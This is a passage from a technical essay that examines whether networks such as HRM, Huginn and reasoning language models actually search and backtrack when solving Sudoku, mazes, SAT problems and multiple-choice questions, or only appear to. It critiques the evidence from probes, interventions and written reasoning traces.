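The rule doesn't refer to Sudoku. The number moves slowly near 0 because the updates there are very small, and it speeds up as it gets further away. An observer who saw only the outputs would see the cell hold a 3 for fifteen passes, then switch to 7 and stay there. It would be natural, but wrong, to say that the system tried the 3, found that it failed and replaced it.

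If c is −0.01 instead, the rule gains a fixed point at −0.1. If the number starts at 0, it drifts down to that point and the output stays at 3, but if it starts anywhere above 0.1, it climbs to 1 and the output becomes 7. So a slight change to the rule can turn a late switch into a permanent mistake, even though the rule never tests either answer.

### Guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found behaviour like this in HRM. The error averaged over the test puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, but the error on a single puzzle usually drops quickly to a fairly low level and stays there for many segments. It then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero.

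They reduced the network's state to two dimensions and traced its path on individual puzzles. Some paths reach the solution within the first few segments. Others stay near one point for a while, then jump straight to the solution. Some failed paths wander or oscillate without settling, and others settle on a wrong answer.

In one puzzle with a late leap, Ren and Liu started the network from many different states. From starts closer to the right resting place, it reached the solution within one or two segments. From starts closer to the wrong one, it stayed stuck there for a long and variable time, sometimes for good. Whether the network ever left the wrong answer therefore depended heavily on where it started. It could still be checking its answer internally, since each segment also receives the puzzle and could compare the two. But the lingering and the leap are not evidence of a check,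 because the one-number rule produces both.

To describe the wrong resting places, Ren and Liu counted conflicts:

E = Σ max(0, count(d, u) − 1), summed over every digit d and every row, column and box u

A row with three 5s, for example, adds 2. In the puzzle they mapped, the wrong answer the network settled on was a shallow local minimum of E. On a straight line from there to the solution, the number of conflicts rose slightly before it fell to zero. They warn that it would be premature to say HRM minimises this count. If it did, the conflicts would help to keep the network at its wrong answer, because every small step away would increase them, whereas a failure signal in a backtracking solver makes the solver abandon a wrong partial answer.

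The clearest case of a network retracting an answer that had not failed comes from very easy puzzles. Ren and Liu gave HRM nearly complete Sudokus with one row or even one cell missing. The network kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time. It often found the correct answer in an early segment and then replaced it with a wrong one, and it sometimes failed in every segment even when only one cell was blank. On the hard test puzzles, by contrast, the network kept a correct answer once it had found it.

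The likely cause is that the network had trained only on hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu added easier versions to the training data, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. If the network revised its answers only when it detected an error, it should not have needed training on easier puzzles to leave a correct grid unchanged.

They also gave HRM more chances at each puzzle. Swapping the digits gives an equivalent Sudoku, but HRM treats it as a new one. Running HRM on nine such versions and taking a majority vote among the runs that finished raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A vote among ten snapshots of HRM from different points in training gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

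These gains show that HRM's success depends on arbitrary features of the puzzle, which is true of both guessing and search with a step limit. Ren and Liu take the gains as a sign that HRM guesses, since a careful reasoner should benefit less from extra attempts. But a depth-first solver that tries digits in numerical order would also benefit from swapped digits if it had to stop after a fixed number of steps, because it would reach the right guess earlier in some versions of the puzzle than in others.

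The additional candidates come from procedures outside the network. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues treat an ordinary run of such a network as following a single path, and add random noise to generate neighbouring paths. Running HRM on nine relabelled versions of a puzzle and taking a vote generates several full answers and chooses among them, so there is a stronger case for saying that the combined system searches than that a single run of the network does.

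### Refining

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, instead described HRM's process as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They first tested whether HRM's two-level design matters. A single-state transformer run repeatedly solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus, slightly more than HRM, while a similar transformer run only once solved at most 0.4%. Performance therefore depended heavily on repetition but not on the two-level design.

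They also changed HRM's states during 1,000 Sudokus and measured the share of cells that it filled correctly, normally 81.8%. Setting the high-level state to zero in the first segment lowered this accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so in the last segment lowered it by 26.0. Stopping all updates to this state from early on reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with only 2.0 when the updates stopped from the fifth segment. When they replaced the high-level state with one from a different Sudoku, accuracy fell by 60 points or more, and the answer moved towards the rules and clues of the other puzzle. Changing the low-level state in a single segment had very little effect.

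These experiments show that the high-level state carries the answer to the particular puzzle. The evidence that this state improves steadily is much weaker. Rodrigues and Kang raised cell accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points by moving later states from the same puzzle into earlier segments, and lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points by moving an earlier state into later segments. They call this "monotonic refinement". But these are averages over 1,000 puzzles, and the averages in the other study were also smooth, although individual puzzles had long plateaus and sudden jumps. As with the Sokoban network's plans, a rising average doesn't show whether the network withdrew anything.

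The "refinement" and "guessing" accounts agree more than their names suggest, because the first describes the average over many cells and puzzles and the second describes what happens to one puzzle over time. They conflict mainly over failures. Rodrigues and Kang followed 200 Sudokus and found that in the 93 solved ones the state settled, with the size of each update falling from about 3.0 to 0.09. In the 107 failures, the state generally kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang present this oscillation as a counterpart of the false resting places, but a state that keeps oscillating has not come to rest. It looks more like the aimless wandering that Ren and Liu list as a separate kind of failure.

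Rodrigues and Kang also come closest to testing for a failure signal. They used probes on the high-level state to detect whether a cell's current digit clashed with another in its row, column or box. The probes were right about 74% of the time after the first segment and 88% after the last. They then removed each probe's direction from the state, which removes the information the probe uses. This changed the results no more than removing a random direction did.

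So HRM's states contain information about broken rules, but there is no evidence that this information makes the network change a digit. It still might, since removing one direction from a state of 512 numbers can leave the same information readable from others, and probes trained from different random starts found somewhat different directions. The researchers also measured overall accuracy, not whether the clashing digits survived. A network that lost this information could stay almost as accurate if it corrected most cells in some other way.

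*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives an example of a positive result in a different kind of solver. Its system changes continuously until it comes to rest, influenced by multipliers that respond to broken rules. It solves all 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, following a single path for each puzzle with no external search procedure. When the researchers replaced the multipliers with noise, it solved 24.2%. When they used a multiplier that weakened correct and incorrect digits alike, it solved none. In this system, revision solves far more puzzles when whether a digit is withdrawn depends on whether it breaks a rule.

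HRM has less to revise in mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found that it had a valid path in 24.7% of 300 mazes after the first segment, 88.7% after the second and about 93% at the end. The exploration and pruning that Wang and colleagues described could still happen within the first two segments, but there is little sign that the network repeatedly reaches dead ends and turns back.

If a maze changes, a network may need to revise its route partway through. Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, trained a smaller version of HRM to navigate mazes with doors that open and close at random. The network started computing each move from the state in which it had finished the last one, and its state moved further from that starting point when a door had just changed. As with the walls that appeared in the Sokoban levels, the trigger was an event outside the network, so the result doesn't show that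 the network can reject a route it has only represented internally.

### Solving time and chains of deductions

The time a network takes can help to separate propagation from backtracking without any reading of its states. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, measured it for a Sudoku solver of another design. In a predictive-coding network, every part has an activity x and receives a prediction x̂ of that activity from other parts. The network adjusts its activities to reduce the total mismatch, called the energy:

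E = ½ Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

Salvatori and Forasassi connected the last layer of a small network to its first so that information could keep circulating. They allowed 1,500 rounds of updates, which they call sweeps.

They graded each puzzle by its *chain depth*, the number of rounds a simple solver needs. In each round, the solver uses the current grid to fill every cell where only one digit fits, or where a digit must go because it fits nowhere else in the row, column or box. If there are no such cells, the solver receives one correct digit. Chain depth therefore approximates the length of the longest chain of deductions in which each depends on the one before.

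Among the puzzles the network solved, those with greater chain depth took more sweeps to reach a correct grid that stayed correct (rank correlation 0.85). Propagation would produce this pattern, since each deduction can only be made after the previous one.

However, chain depth does not count the wrong guesses that a backtracking solver would spend its time on, because the reference solver is given a correct digit whenever it is stuck. Puzzles with long chains may also require more guesses, so a backtracking network could show a similar correlation. One could test whether the network backtracks by comparing puzzles with the same chain depth but different numbers of backtracks in a conventional solver, just as one could vary the length of a maze's dead ends without changing its solution. The network also solved only 68.2% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and 18% of those with a chain depth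 of 15 or more. If it failed on most of the puzzles that require guesses, the correlation is little evidence of how it handles them.

A second version carries its answer from one stage of settling to the next, as HRM and TRM do. It has a tenth as many weights and solves 85.7% of the puzzles. Its solving time correlates only weakly with chain depth (0.32), but this doesn't show that it uses a different method. Solving time is counted in stages of many sweeps each, and this version solves 80% of the puzzles in the first stage, so most puzzles have the same solving time.

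Salvatori and Forasassi also prove that the network has exactly one resting place, and reaches it from any start, if every step round the loop is a *contraction*. A contraction always brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The network then cannot get stuck in a rival answer, although its one resting place may still be wrong.

Even then, answers can change along the way. For example, the rule s ← 0.9s + 0.1 moves s a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 on every pass. If s starts at 0 and the output is read as before, the output is 3 until the seventh pass and 7 from then on. Throughout, s moves towards 1, the only value where it can settle. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several successors of HRM and TRM that build in this sort of behaviour, including one that enforces convergence to a stable state. Their answers may still change from round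 to round, but the changes would be even weaker evidence of search.

### Changing answers to questions

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) makes the boldest claim about backtracking in this family. It studies Huginn-0125, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. The model runs two layers once, then a block of four layers repeatedly, then two final layers that produce the next word. It was trained with a random number of repetitions, so the final layers learned to decode the state after any of them. Each decoded state is therefore the answer the model would give if it stopped there. This avoids the main doubt about using the logit lens on the chess network, whose output stage had learned to decode only the last layer.

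They wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and ran the model for 30 steps on each, with the options in 25 different orders. In their lead example, they tell the model that a starfish isn't a fish and ask what it is. The model first gives all the options similar probabilities, then favours "fish", and finally settles on "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye count a backtracking event when all of the following happen:

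1. One option is the most probable for at least three steps in a row.
2. A different option later leads for at least three steps in a row.
3. The second option is the final answer.

In the standard version of the questions, 32% of cases contained such an event. In 72% of these events, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate language tool. The new answer was correct 52% of the time.

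This definition covers the second of the four questions and half of the fourth. It doesn't establish commitment, because an option with 26% counts as the leader if each of the others has less. It also doesn't require failure, because an option can lose its lead when a better one gains support, as the expensive corridor did in the Bellman-Ford example.

The 72% fits that explanation well. "Fish" is closely associated with "starfish", and the model may need only a few steps to compute such associations. The statement that starfish aren't fish may take longer to have an effect. If the association and the statement add to the options' scores at different times, "fish" leads first and "echinoderm" later, even though the model never evaluated and rejected "fish". Cui and Ye describe the later steps as verification and correction, but they didn't intervene on the activations. They could suppress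 "fish" in the early steps and see when "echinoderm" takes the lead. If it did so at the usual time, its rise would not depend on the model first rejecting "fish".

When the researchers replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, the model's probabilities settled sooner. The abstract says this shortened the exploration by 54%, but according to the main text, the standard questions took 54% more steps than these easier questions, which means the easier ones took about 35% fewer. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps. Both results show that the model's computation depends on how well the options fit. But they would also be expected if the model only added up evidence for each option, since the probabilities would take longer to settle when the options have similar support and may never settle when no option has strong support.

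### Does changing the answer help?

Cui and Ye report that accuracy is 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in cases without it, and conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. They don't say whether they mean percentage points. If the new answer is correct in 52% of cases and the two figures cover the same cases, accuracy without backtracking would be 18% if they mean points, or about 39% if they mean a relative gain. An accuracy of 18% would be lower than the 25% expected from picking one of four options at random.

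Either way, the comparison is between cases where the model changed its answer and different cases where it didn't, so the gap could be just as large if revising made the answers worse. Suppose that the model changes its answer in 32 of 100 cases, and that 20 of those answers were right before the change and 17 after it. If it is right in 12 of the other 68 cases, it scores 53% where it changed its answer and 18% where it didn't. The gap is 35 points, even though the changes left three fewer correct answers.

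The breakdown of abandoned answers is more informative than the gap. The closest wrong option accounts for 72% of them, the next closest for 22% and the least similar for 6%. These add up to 100%, so if they cover every event, the model never abandoned a correct answer, and its changes turned a wrong answer into a right one about half the time. That would be good evidence that revision helps, whatever causes the revision. (Chance would then be 33% for each wrong option, not the 25% that Cui and Ye use, but 72% is still far above it.) But if they counted only events in which the abandoned answer was wrong, the breakdown leaves out the harmful changes.

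Their recordings should already be enough to answer this. Each reading is what the model would output if it stopped there, so one can compare its accuracy on the same cases before and after the change, and count both the right answers it lost and the ones it gained.

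## Backtracking written out in a model's text

Cui and Ye recorded their model changing its answer before it had written anything. Most language models that reason at length do so in text, which is full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Backtracking in text requires much less of the network, because each new token comes from a fresh pass with access to everything written so far. The text serves as memory, and the network only has to choose the next step.

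Suppose a network has written S, A, B for the small maze. B is a dead end, so it should visit C next, the untried neighbour of S. To write C, the network has to detect, in a single pass, that B leads nowhere and find the last place it wrote that still has an untried neighbour. This could take the same few layers however long the dead end is, whereas backtracking entirely within one pass would take more layers for a longer dead end.

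### Learning to write a depth-first search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next step of a depth-first search. Each input listed a graph's links and the vertices the search had visited up to a random point. The network had to name the next vertex, and any valid choice counted as correct. The researchers made short and long backtracks equally common.

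Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, whereas path merging needs more layers for longer paths. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger networks needed fewer training examples, but each example took so much more computation that total computation was no lower. It didn't help to split each step into two easier ones, in which the network first picked a visited vertex with an unvisited child and then named the child.

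These networks only continued a correct trace by one step, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could complete a search of their own, where a wrong step would become part of the input for every later step.

### Decisions that depend on the wrong things

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, by Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, suggests why larger graphs are hard even when the network has enough layers. Before a depth-first search leaves a vertex with k children, the network has to check that the search has visited all of them, using evidence scattered through the text. If the network retrieves each piece of evidence correctly with probability r, it retrieves all of them correctly with probability rᵏ. When r is 0.99, that probability is 96% for four children and 53% for 64.

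Accuracy in their experiments fell roughly this way. Listing the visited children again at every step fixed the problem, but for 64 children it made the text 16 times as long. A network could also learn the 64-child task without the lists, though it needed at least twice as many rounds of training. The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained may have had the same difficulty, since their input didn't mark which vertices still had unvisited children.

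A second problem remains even when each step lists everything the network needs. Phua and colleagues illustrate the kind of search they study with a puzzle of three true-or-false variables and four clauses, each of which must contain at least one true statement:

1. v₁ or v₂ or v₃
2. not-v₁ or not-v₂
3. not-v₁ or v₂ or not-v₃
4. v₁ or not-v₂ or not-v₃

The search first makes v₁ true, and clause 2 then forces v₂ to be false. Next it makes v₃ true, which breaks clause 3. It takes that choice back and makes v₃ false, which satisfies every clause. (Full propagation would have avoided the mistake, because by then clause 3 had only not-v₃ left.)

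The decision to backtrack should depend only on the current state, which here contains a broken clause. The search has the same options from that state however it got there. But a transformer trained on whole traces also receives the history as input, and can learn to rely on whatever tended to come before backtracking in its training data.

The researchers tested this by training six-layer transformers on 5,000 traces from puzzles with 50 variables and 200 clauses. The network chose the variables and values and decided when to backtrack. An ordinary program did the propagation, flagged broken clauses and returned to an earlier choice when the network backtracked. The researchers then collected 28,420 pairs of moments with the same state but different histories. The network chose the same action in both moments of a pair only 71% of the time.

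To fix this, the researchers masked the network's attention so that each step could attend to the puzzle and the current state but not to the earlier steps. With the mask, the network chose the same action in every pair, as the design guarantees. The researchers also tested both networks with the earlier steps deleted from the input.

| Puzzles solved | Full history in the input | History deleted |
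|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Transformer with the mask | 28.9% | 93.4% |

The masked network does badly on the full text even though it can't read the history. Phua and colleagues attribute this to the text's length, which pushes the current step into positions that were rare or absent in training. The puzzles themselves are easy. A small network given only the state solved 99.2% of them, and simple hand-written rules solved them all with the help of the same program.

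The mask makes the network consistent, but no better at detecting when to backtrack. With its history in place, the ordinary transformer was slightly better at telling broken states from sound ones, scoring 0.944 compared with 0.904 for the masked network (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Without the history, the ordinary transformer's score fell to 0.772. Both networks missed about half of the broken clauses when a probability above 50% counted as a decision to backtrack.

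Missing a dead end does far less harm than rejecting a good state, because the search can still turn back later, whereas rejecting a good state may cut off the only solution. In an experiment that added errors to a perfect detector of dead ends, the search still solved every puzzle when the detector missed half of the dead ends, but only 55.9% when it rejected a fifth of the good states.

In these experiments, the outside program signals failure, and the network learns to respond. Without that program, no network solved more than a negligible share of the puzzles. The researchers also trained separate networks to recognise dead ends before any clause had broken, but this didn't improve the search.

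### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the written search has to be about the puzzle. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. In the standard training text, a log of an A\* search came between the maze and the correct route. The log recorded each square that the search added to its list to explore or finished exploring, along with the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance to the goal. For a second set of networks, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze kept its correct route but had a different maze's log.

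A network trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of mazes without loops. One trained with the right logs solved 79.9%, and one trained with the wrong logs solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes, which can contain loops, the network trained with the right logs solved 56.2%, and the one trained with the wrong logs solved 89.1%.

The researchers also checked every step of the logs that the networks wrote. Among correct answers on the loop-free mazes, 97.7% of the logs from the network trained on the right logs were valid searches, compared with none from the other network. Further training that rewarded only correct routes raised the other network's score to 99.5%, but it still wrote no valid logs. On cave-like mazes, the same training raised the score of a network first trained on the right logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

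An A\* log contains many routes that the search abandons. A network trained on shuffled logs therefore learns to write text that looks like backtracking but has no connection to a failure in the maze it has to solve. Its correct routes must come from some computation that the log doesn't describe. The extra tokens may simply let the network do more computation.

This doesn't show that a network trained on correct logs ignores them, since two networks can reach similar scores by different methods. Performance also dropped when only some of the logs were wrong, and recovered as the share of wrong logs rose further. A more direct test would be to change a correct log partway through, for example by closing off a square on the best route, and check whether the final route avoids that square.

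### Does "wait" have a cause and an effect?

There is better evidence of real checking in a model that Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained to play a number game. Given 20, 14 and 40, for instance, it has to combine them to make 28. It writes one attempt after another and marks each with "not 28" or "this works":

- 40 − 14 − 20 = −10 (the model's slip, as the result is really 6)
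- 40 − 14 + 20 = 46
- 40 + 14 − 20 = 34
- 40 + 14 + 20 = 74
- 40 × 14 / 20 = 28

The first four attempts come in the order a depth-first search would try plus and minus signs. The second attempt keeps 40 − 14 and changes only the last sign, and the third goes back to the sign before it.

In most layers, a probe on the activations just before the verdict identified with over 90% accuracy whether the attempt had succeeded. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The researchers found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads read the target number from the question. Switching off as few as three of these disabled the check.

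Turning such heads off made the model's predictions after a correct attempt closely resemble those after a wrong one. This suggests that the heads signal success, and that the model writes "not" and moves on when the signal is missing. This is still a test of the attempt, and the interventions show that it controls whether the model continues. The answer to the third of the four questions is therefore close to yes for this task, where checking an answer only requires comparing two numbers.

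The cause of a "wait" in a general reasoning model is harder to identify. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their activations partway through the text. On easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted a lot, so these phrases are linked to changes inside the model. The results were inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift happened at the same moment, and without knowing that, we can't say whether either caused the other.

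A "wait" can also come too late to affect the answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before a jump in the answer's probability from those after it. After the jump, the model is usually rechecking a result it has already reached.

Two interventions show that a model may backtrack in its text for reasons unrelated to an error. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) takes a direction from the activations of a model before its reasoning training and adds it to the activations of the trained version. This makes the trained model backtrack more, and not simply by making words like "wait" more likely. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), changing the first word of a response, say from "Okay" to "Let", could switch a model between straightforward reasoning and reasoning with frequent backtracking. The question was the same,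 and the first word comes before the model has written anything that could fail.

The same study found that backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions and raised it on arithmetic with altered rules. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that accuracy on competition mathematics falls as the number of words like "wait" rises, but harder problems may produce both more of these words and more errors. Blocking the words altogether can reduce accuracy, according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). This result is also hard to interpret, because a model can reconsider without writing "wait", and blocking a common word may disturb the text in other ways.

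At least some models can locate an error when prompted to. In a test described in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers inserted a single mistake into a chain of arithmetic or the solution of an equation. A model with four billion weights often identified the exact step containing the mistake, though it sometimes chose a later one. One could test whether errors also make a model backtrack without a prompt by giving it two copies of the same partial solution, one with a mistake and one without, and comparing how often it turns back. If it writes "wait" equally often in both, it does so out of habit and not in response to the mistake.

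### The network, or the network with its text

Over many passes, the number-game model writes out candidates, tests each one and settles on one that works. The model and its text together are therefore searching by the working definition, although no single pass tries several combinations. The order of the attempts might be a routine learned in training, but that wouldn't rule out search, since a programmed depth-first search also follows a fixed order.

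Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) make this division of labour explicit in *Planning with Transformers* by running a small transformer in a loop with an external memory. In one version the memory is a stack, and the network can read only the top item. It writes new instructions onto the stack, and the loop continues with whichever is then on top. This setup can carry out a depth-first search in mazes. Between passes, the stack holds the whole record of what remains to be done, much as the 1962 theorem prover kept its untried cases on tape. It seems clear that the theorem prover was searching, even though its processor held only one case at a time.

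Text is a less convenient memory than a stack because a language model can't erase what it has written. To backtrack, it has to add more text, and the abandoned branch remains in the input, where it can still influence later steps. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing and rebuilding a language model's text at each decision, which would serve the same purpose as their mask without retraining, but they haven't tested this.

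Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning happens in its text. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should assume by default that the important steps happen in the activations and that the text only partly records them. Wang makes an exception for tasks that force the answer to depend on the written steps. To show that the text matters in a particular case, an experimenter would have to change the content of a relevant step while keeping the amount of computation the same, and find that the answer changes with it.

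Written backtracking alone is therefore not sufficient evidence that a network is searching. The network trained on shuffled logs constantly writes revisions, but the search it describes is not a search of its maze. A defender of the test could reasonably reply that the routes in the text were never the network's plans, so it didn't revise a plan. But then nobody can apply the test by reading the text alone. An experimenter would first have to show that the model uses what it wrote, for instance by changing a recorded failure to a success and checking whether the model then stops looking for alternatives.
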